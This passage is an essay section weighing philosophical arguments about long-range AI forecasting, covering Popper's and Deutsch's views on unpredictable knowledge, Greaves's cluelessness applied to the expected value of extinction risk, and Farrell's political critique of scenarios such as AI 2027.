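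A low estimate of the risk isn't necessarily a reason for governments to relax. One of Hanania's readers remarked that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If a government used their optimism as a reason not to act, it would remove one of the things that made them optimistic.

### Popper and Deutsch on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some forecasts are impossible however skilled the forecaster. Kruus summarises the argument in three steps:

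1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict what people will come to know, because anyone who could do so would know it already.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

This argument applies especially to forecasts about AI, because the technology's main promise is faster discovery. If AI compressed a century of research into ten years, forecasting 2036 would be as hard as forecasting 2126 would have been without it.

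But Popper's argument rules out only forecasts that depend on the content of future discoveries. Someone who doesn't know a lock's combination can still predict that a thief with enough time will open it. Tsiolkovsky's prediction about rockets was of this kind. Popper also allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, such as the effect of a tax. Most forecasts about values, however, probably do depend on future discoveries. A medieval scholar could hardly have predicted what people now think about animals or democracy without first coming up with many of the arguments behind those views.

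Deutsch accepts that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, and still calls himself an optimist. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he writes that people in 1900 had never thought of nuclear power or the internet, even as unlikely possibilities. His optimism is the principle that all evils are due to insufficient knowledge. On this view, people with the right knowledge can achieve anything the laws of physics don't forbid, which includes ending ageing and poverty, and presumably aligning AI.

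This principle doesn't imply that people will solve their problems in time. A cure for a plague may be possible, but everyone may die before anybody finds it. It doesn't favour good aims either, because a tyrant with the right knowledge could also solve the problem of preventing revolts. Deutsch thinks open societies correct their mistakes faster because they tolerate criticism. That has been a good reason for hope, but a tyrant might lose little by silencing people if his AI systems criticised one another's engineering and never his rule.

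### Cluelessness

Some philosophers doubt that we can even tell whether the distant effects of our actions are good or bad. In one of James Lenman's examples, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Nobody could have blamed the bandit for his mercy, but the distant effects of his choice were far larger than the immediate ones.

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, divides such cases into two kinds in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. In *simple cluelessness*, nobody has reason to expect the unknown effects to favour one choice over the other. Sparing the woman was as likely to prevent a Hitler as to produce one, so the bandit could ignore both possibilities. In *complex cluelessness*, there are reasons on both sides but no clear way to weigh them. Alignment research, for example, might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make AI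 more useful and so encourage companies to build dangerous systems sooner.

Kruus applies the idea to the value of the whole future. Under strong cluelessness, we have no more reason to expect a good future than an equally bad one. The expected value of humanity's survival is then zero, no matter how many people would live, and Kruus finds that some global health charities do more good per dollar than efforts to prevent extinction.

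Under weak cluelessness, we have some evidence about the future's value but should allow for great uncertainty. The size of the future then has an enormous influence on expected value. Kruus cites an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that 10²⁴ people may live in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10¹⁶ lives in expectation, if those lives were good. If there were instead a 50.01% chance that they would be good and a 49.99% chance that they would be equally bad, the expected gain would fall by a factor of 5,000 but still equal two trillion good lives. This gain depends entirely on the difference between 50.01% and 49.99%, which is much smaller than anyone can judge.

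Someone may therefore refuse to choose an exact number. If p is the probability of a good future worth +V, and the alternative is a bad one worth −V, the expected value is

(2p − 1) × V.

If someone can only narrow p to between 40% and 60%, the expected value lies between −0.2V and +0.2V. A larger cosmic endowment raises V, which widens this range in both directions, but it still includes zero.

Strong cluelessness seems to me to go too far. Hardly anyone wants to create misery for its own sake, which is at least a small reason to expect more good than harm. Weak cluelessness is much harder to reject, and it should trouble confident pessimists as much as confident optimists.

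### Whether forecasts hide political choices

Other critics think long-run forecasts do political harm. In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker, a science writer trained as an astrophysicist, attacks Silicon Valley's hopes for superintelligence and space settlement. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of the book for Lawfare, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) compares these hopes to alchemy, which also promised endless wealth and life. The Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II wasted his realm's money on alchemists seeking the philosopher's stone.

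The comparison doesn't refute anything by itself, because alchemists failed since chemical methods can't turn lead into gold, whereas solar power and robots already exist. Farrell has a better argument in another essay, *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*. People normally think of the past as fixed and the future as open. He says that much writing about AI reverses this by starting from a fixed future, in which either people master the machines or the machines master them. Present concerns then matter only if they make one of those endings more likely.

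Farrell accepts that thought experiments can help people think about the unknown, but he objects when policymakers treat them as predictions and so lose sight of the many other futures people could choose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a related objection to predictions of extinction, telling Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. A promise of a flourishing galaxy falls even further short of that standard, since nobody alive today could check it.

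Forecasters can reply that good forecasts make choices easier to see. Farrell's example of the genre is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Its two endings depend on whether a small committee decides to slow down, and *AI 2027* offered prizes for alternatives written by readers. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also warns of serious risks, but says that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable". Refusing to forecast wouldn't return the decision to voters either, because companies would keep building AI and the public would have less warning of where it might lead.

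That is a fair defence of conditional forecasts like Brundage's. It works less well for *AI 2027*, because most of Farrell's complaint still applies to a story in which a few people choose between two endings. It doesn't defend Musk's statement that "this is the future we shall bring into being". An optimistic forecast can make itself less likely to come true, because people who believe that AI's wealth will reach everyone anyway have little reason to demand a legal share of it while governments still need their work and taxes.
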